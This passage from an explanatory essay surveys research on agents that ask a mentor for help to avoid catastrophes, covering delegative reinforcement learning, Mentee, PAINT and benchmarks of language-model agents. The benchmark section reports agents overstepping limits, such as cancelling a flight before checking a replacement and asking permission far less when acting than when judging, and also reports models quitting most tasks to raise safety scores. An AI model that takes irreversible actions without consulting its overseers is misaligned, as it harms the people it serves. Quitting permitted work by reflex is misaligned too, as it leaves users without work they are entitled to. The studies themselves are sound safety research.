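A sane mentor never enters a trap, so any action that the true hypothesis allows the mentor to take is safe. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, but it doesn't need to when they all allow the action.

Suppose the robot gives equal probability to two hypotheses. In the first, the ice is sound and the villager crosses on 10% of the trips she steers. In the second, the ice is thin and she never crosses. Whenever the robot draws "sound" and wants to cross, crossing is forbidden under the second hypothesis, so the robot lets her choose. If she crosses even once, the robot can rule out thin ice and cross by itself from then on. If she takes the road 44 times in a row, the probability of sound ice falls below 1%, and a robot with a 1% threshold gives up on the lake. If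 the ice is sound, there is still about a 1% chance that she does this and the robot permanently loses a good route.

Delegation can't go on indefinitely, because the mentor's choices always count against some hypothesis. Either she takes the action and refutes the hypotheses that implied it should be avoided, or she keeps avoiding it and the hypotheses that implied it should be taken lose probability.

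Kosoy proves that regret, as a share of the total value of the agent's future, is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and that the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent looks sixteen times as far ahead, the regret bound halves and the bound on delegations roughly doubles. Regret is measured against the best possible policy rather than the mentor's, so a patient agent can outperform its mentor.

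The bound gets worse quickly as the list of hypotheses grows. With ten times as many, the agent has to look about a million times as far ahead to get the same guarantee, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof also requires finitely many states and actions, and the designer has to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular discount factor.

### Asking when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee as an alternative to reckless exploration. Mentee considers every computable world and has a prior over the policies its mentor might be following. Most of the time it does whatever has the highest expected reward under its beliefs. It explores only by deferring to the mentor, which it does more often the more it expects to learn.

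Expected information gain measures how far the agent expects its beliefs about the world and the mentor to move if the mentor takes over for m steps. Mentee defers with probability

Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) · G(m, k)},

where the sum runs over every length m and every k from 0 to m − 1. G(m, k) is the information that the agent expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps with the mentor, and η is a constant that sets how readily it defers. The weights add up to 1, so the result is a probability. Including the estimates from recent steps helps a spell of deferring last long enough for the agent to learn what it expected to learn.

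The probability of deferring goes to zero because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If it began with 1,024 equally likely combinations of world and mentor, it would have ten bits to learn. If it expected to learn at least a tenth of a bit from each separate spell with the mentor, there could be at most a hundred spells on average. Cohen and colleagues also prove that Mentee's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's.

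That second theorem compares the two policies from Mentee's current position, so it would hold even if Mentee had already fallen through the ice. Cohen and colleagues guarantee that the agent explores safely if its mentor is trustworthy, but they acknowledge that it may still destroy itself while doing what it believes is best. For example, if Mentee thinks there is a 5% chance of thin ice, crossing has a higher expected reward than taking the road, and it may cross without asking anyone.

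They tested an approximate version on a 10 × 10 grid. Some squares held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and others held traps that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

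This experiment shows that an agent can learn where the traps are from a mentor with no skill at the task. It was an easy case, though, because the mentor never made a mistake about a trap and Mentee's prior included the kind of policy the mentor followed.

### Carrying answers over to similar states

A robot on a real lake never encounters exactly the same conditions twice, so it must be able to apply the mentor's earlier answers to new situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that even this ability isn't enough in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

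They get a positive result by assuming the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, such as "cross if the temperature is below x" for some unknown x. For a class like this, the situations the agent meets must also not cluster too tightly.

Their other assumption is local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s, and let π(s) be the mentor's choice in s. For any two states s and s′,

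|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · (distance between s and s′).

In other words, following advice meant for a nearby state is almost as safe as following the right advice. L resembles the smoothness bound in SafeOpt, but the agent doesn't need to know its value. It only has to measure how far the present state is from states in which it asked before. It also doesn't need an unbroken chain of safe tests. If the villager steers the robot onto the ice at 150 metres, the robot can start using that route, even though it could never have certified a way past the warm current on its own.

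In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in an MDP that may contain traps and infinitely many states. At each step, the agent predicts what the mentor would do. If it has a record of the mentor choosing that action in a state within distance ε of the current one, it takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

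The proof builds this agent from an ordinary prediction algorithm in three reductions, each of which turns a method for an easier problem into a method for a harder one.

1. The starting algorithm sees the mentor's choice after every round, and its mistakes grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. If it sees the choice in only k random rounds on average, it makes at most about T/k times as many mistakes.
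2. The distance check limits the damage. A mistake can happen only within ε of a state where the mentor made the same choice, so it adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe.
3. An error with lasting effects can spoil every later step, so the total reward lost is at most T + 1 times the total added risk.

Suppose the state is a single number, such as the temperature, and T is 10,000. If we ignore constants and logarithms, then with k = 1,000 and ε = 0.01 the agent makes about 10 mistakes. Each mistake adds 0.01 to the risk, for a total of 0.1, so the agent loses a reward of about 1,000 out of 10,000. It asks roughly 1,000 questions at random, and up to another 100 or so to cover the range of temperatures at a spacing of 0.01.

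In n dimensions, covering the space takes about (1/ε)ⁿ questions. The best balance between mistakes and questions makes both the lost reward and the number of questions grow as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)).

The exponent is below 1, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and the agent asks for help less and less often. Regret here compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the mentor. If the robot sinks when the villager would have kept delivering, it therefore counts as failing for the rest of the run.

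When n is large, the exponent is so close to 1 that the guarantee means little in practice.

| Dimensions n | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Steps until 10% are questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | 930,000 | 10²⁰² |

At one step per second, 10²² steps would take more than twenty thousand times the age of the universe. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" for large n and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They note that an earlier bound for infinite state spaces has the same exponent, even though it assumes that every error is recoverable. The slow rate therefore seems to come from the size of the space rather than from the traps. They suggest starting the agent with recorded examples so that it wouldn't have to cover the whole space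 by asking.

The three designs rest on different assumptions.

| Design | Requirement for the mentor | Requirement for the agent | What the agent approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | The best possible policy |
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | Explores safely | Priors that include the true world and the mentor's policy | At least the mentor's value from its present position |
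| Plaut and colleagues | Follows a policy from a known, learnable class | An exact measure of distance between states | The mentor's average reward over the whole run |

### Calling for help after the mistake

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduces PAINT, a method in which the agent instead calls for help when it estimates that it is already in a state it can't leave by itself, for example because it has knocked a mug out of reach. A person then puts everything back. Such a state is irreversible for the robot but not for the person, so the robot is like one that has fallen into the shallow lake and needs a tow.

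During each reset, the person also labels recent states as reversible or irreversible. Every state after an irreversible one is irreversible too, so a binary search can find the first, and a run of 1,000 states needs only about ten labels. The agent trains a classifier on the labels and uses it to decide when to call for help. It also learns to avoid irreversible states, because the method gives them a lower value than any reward could produce.

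On two simulated tasks, moving a mug and inserting a peg, the agent needed 80 and 124 resets, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. In a maze with trenches, it needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. The classifier marked the route to the goal as reversible and everything else as irreversible, including many places from which the agent could easily have returned. Xie and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it kept the agent on the useful path. But if the shortest route ran through one of those places, the agent would have learned to avoid it.

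Xie and colleagues didn't test PAINT on a physical robot. The agent also has to make irreversible mistakes before the classifier can recognise them, so the method is suitable only where someone can repair the damage.

### Language models that don't ask

Recent experiments have tested a more basic ability, whether language-model agents with access to tools stop when they should. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave twelve models 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions, such as letting a delivery person into a house when it wasn't clear who was meant. Telling the models they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm, or needed more information, raised it by 0.40 and lowered their helpfulness score by only 0.03.

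The averages hide large differences between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and more than doubled its safety score, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit. Helpfulness scores were low from the start, partly because the simulator was designed to make the agents fail, so quitting sacrificed little helpfulness. The same instruction might reduce helpfulness more on easier tasks. An agent also learns nothing from quitting unless someone responds to its concerns.

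An agent may also recognise that it should ask and still not do so. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, showed ten models a proposed action and asked whether they would take it, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Models then had to carry out the same kinds of task with tools. All of them chose to ask less often when acting than when judging, and for one the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

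Models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, such as deleting a file permanently instead of moving it to the trash. Across such pairs, the share of cases in which they chose to act fell by 17 to 63 percentage points. These figures are rough because more than half of the pairs that varied reversibility or the stakes also changed something else.

Asking too late can be as bad as not asking. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cancelled a flight, found that they couldn't book a replacement, and only then reported the problem. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, where the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. The best model got both right in 59.5% of pairs. Skill at holding back was largely independent of skill at the tasks, so more capable models won't necessarily be better at holding back.

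A designer can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by writing down which actions need permission. Three of Pochampally's models followed explicit rules almost perfectly. But rules cover only the hazards the designer thought of, whereas the theoretical designs make the agent ask whenever it doesn't know enough.

### What a mentor may miss

The theorems all rely on the mentor, and mentors make mistakes. If the villager approves or forbids the robot's plans, her approval is a test like the loaded sledge, and the same limits apply to the share of dangerous crossings she would approve.

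Cohen and colleagues think that mentors are better at choosing actions than at approving them. A very dangerous plan may be too complicated and unfamiliar for a person to think of, yet the same person may not see the danger if an agent proposes it. Mentee's mentor therefore only has to act as it would have anyway, without judging any plans. This is a good answer to the problem of exploration, but Mentee can still think of such a plan on its own and carry it out while pursuing reward.

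A mentor who takes over halfway through a plan also may not understand what the agent has set in motion. A mentor who would never build a nuclear reactor might press the wrong button in one the agent had half finished. One remedy would be a shared diary in which the mentor explains each step before taking it. An agent restricted to what the mentor might do would then have to explain its steps too, and the mentor could read the explanations before acting.

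Kosoy's assumption is especially likely to fail if the mentor is occasionally careless. Suppose each crossing carries a 1% chance of sinking, and the villager crosses once without sinking. The robot assumes that a sane mentor would never take such a risk, so it concludes that crossing is safe and does it every day until it sinks.

Kosoy's earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, allows for "corrupt" states in which neither the mentor nor the reward signal is reliable, as long as the mentor knows how to avoid them. But it calls this requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", because the mentor must be able to avoid any catastrophe. According to *New paper* (2019), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another variant lets the agent handle catastrophes that the mentor couldn't have handled alone.

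### When similar states differ

The design by Plaut and colleagues can instead fail because of how it measures similarity. If the robot measures similarity only by position along the shore, it will keep using the villager's answers after the ice has thinned, just as SafeOpt would keep using old certificates. Plaut and colleagues compare a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray with one of 3.1 millimetres. The two normally carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a good description of the two cases would treat them as far apart. They add that the agent needs only the distances between cases, not the description itself.

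This doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to supply distances that reflect the danger. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. But some such assumption is unavoidable. They prove that without local generalization, an agent can't reliably avoid catastrophe even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

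An experiment on harmless tasks suggests that reusing answers is difficult in practice. In *How²* (2025), an agent asked a teacher how-to questions and stored the replies. It could take more than two thirds of its answers from memory, but then it succeeded only 38% to 56% of the time. The agent asked more questions on harder tasks, so the stored answers may not have been the main cause of the failures.

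### The price of a question

One useful answer may be worth a long wait, but an agent that keeps meeting new situations will need many. At Mentee's rate of 6.7%, if one villager supervised a hundred such robots, six or seven would need her at any moment. The rate falls towards zero in all three designs, but the table above shows how long that can take for Plaut and colleagues' agent.

Some agents also can't wait for a mentor to answer. A robot on the shore can stand still until the villager picks up the radio, but a helicopter in a sudden gust needs an answer within a second. Plaut and colleagues have in mind a backup driver in the car or a surgeon in the operating theatre, who can take over at once. Without someone that close, the agent needs a safe way to pause, or it has to ask before it reaches a situation where it can't wait.

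### What no mentor would do

Like pessimism, a mentor who never crosses the ice can keep the robot off it even when it is safe. If the villager avoids the lake because her grandfather drowned there, Kosoy's robot will always take the road, even if it estimates that the danger is low enough to justify crossing. Plaut and colleagues' robot will copy her, and there is no proof that it will do better. Mentee may cross on its own initiative, but it would then be taking a risk that its mentor didn't take.

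Kosoy answers that the mentor needs to take the best action only occasionally. A villager who crosses the ice once in a hundred trips is enough, although the robot will need more delegations to learn from her than from one who crosses once in ten. This helps with routes that people rarely use, but not with routes that nobody has tried. If nobody has tested the ice or found indirect evidence about it, the mentor can only give the robot a guess.

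Cohen and colleagues compare the mentor to a parent who lets a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try. They know of no agent that has a stronger guarantee than theirs in general environments and to which their theorem about destruction doesn't apply. Plaut and colleagues would like agents to learn caution without a mentor, the way someone who survives serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Their present agent can't do this, because it learns only from its mentor's answers.
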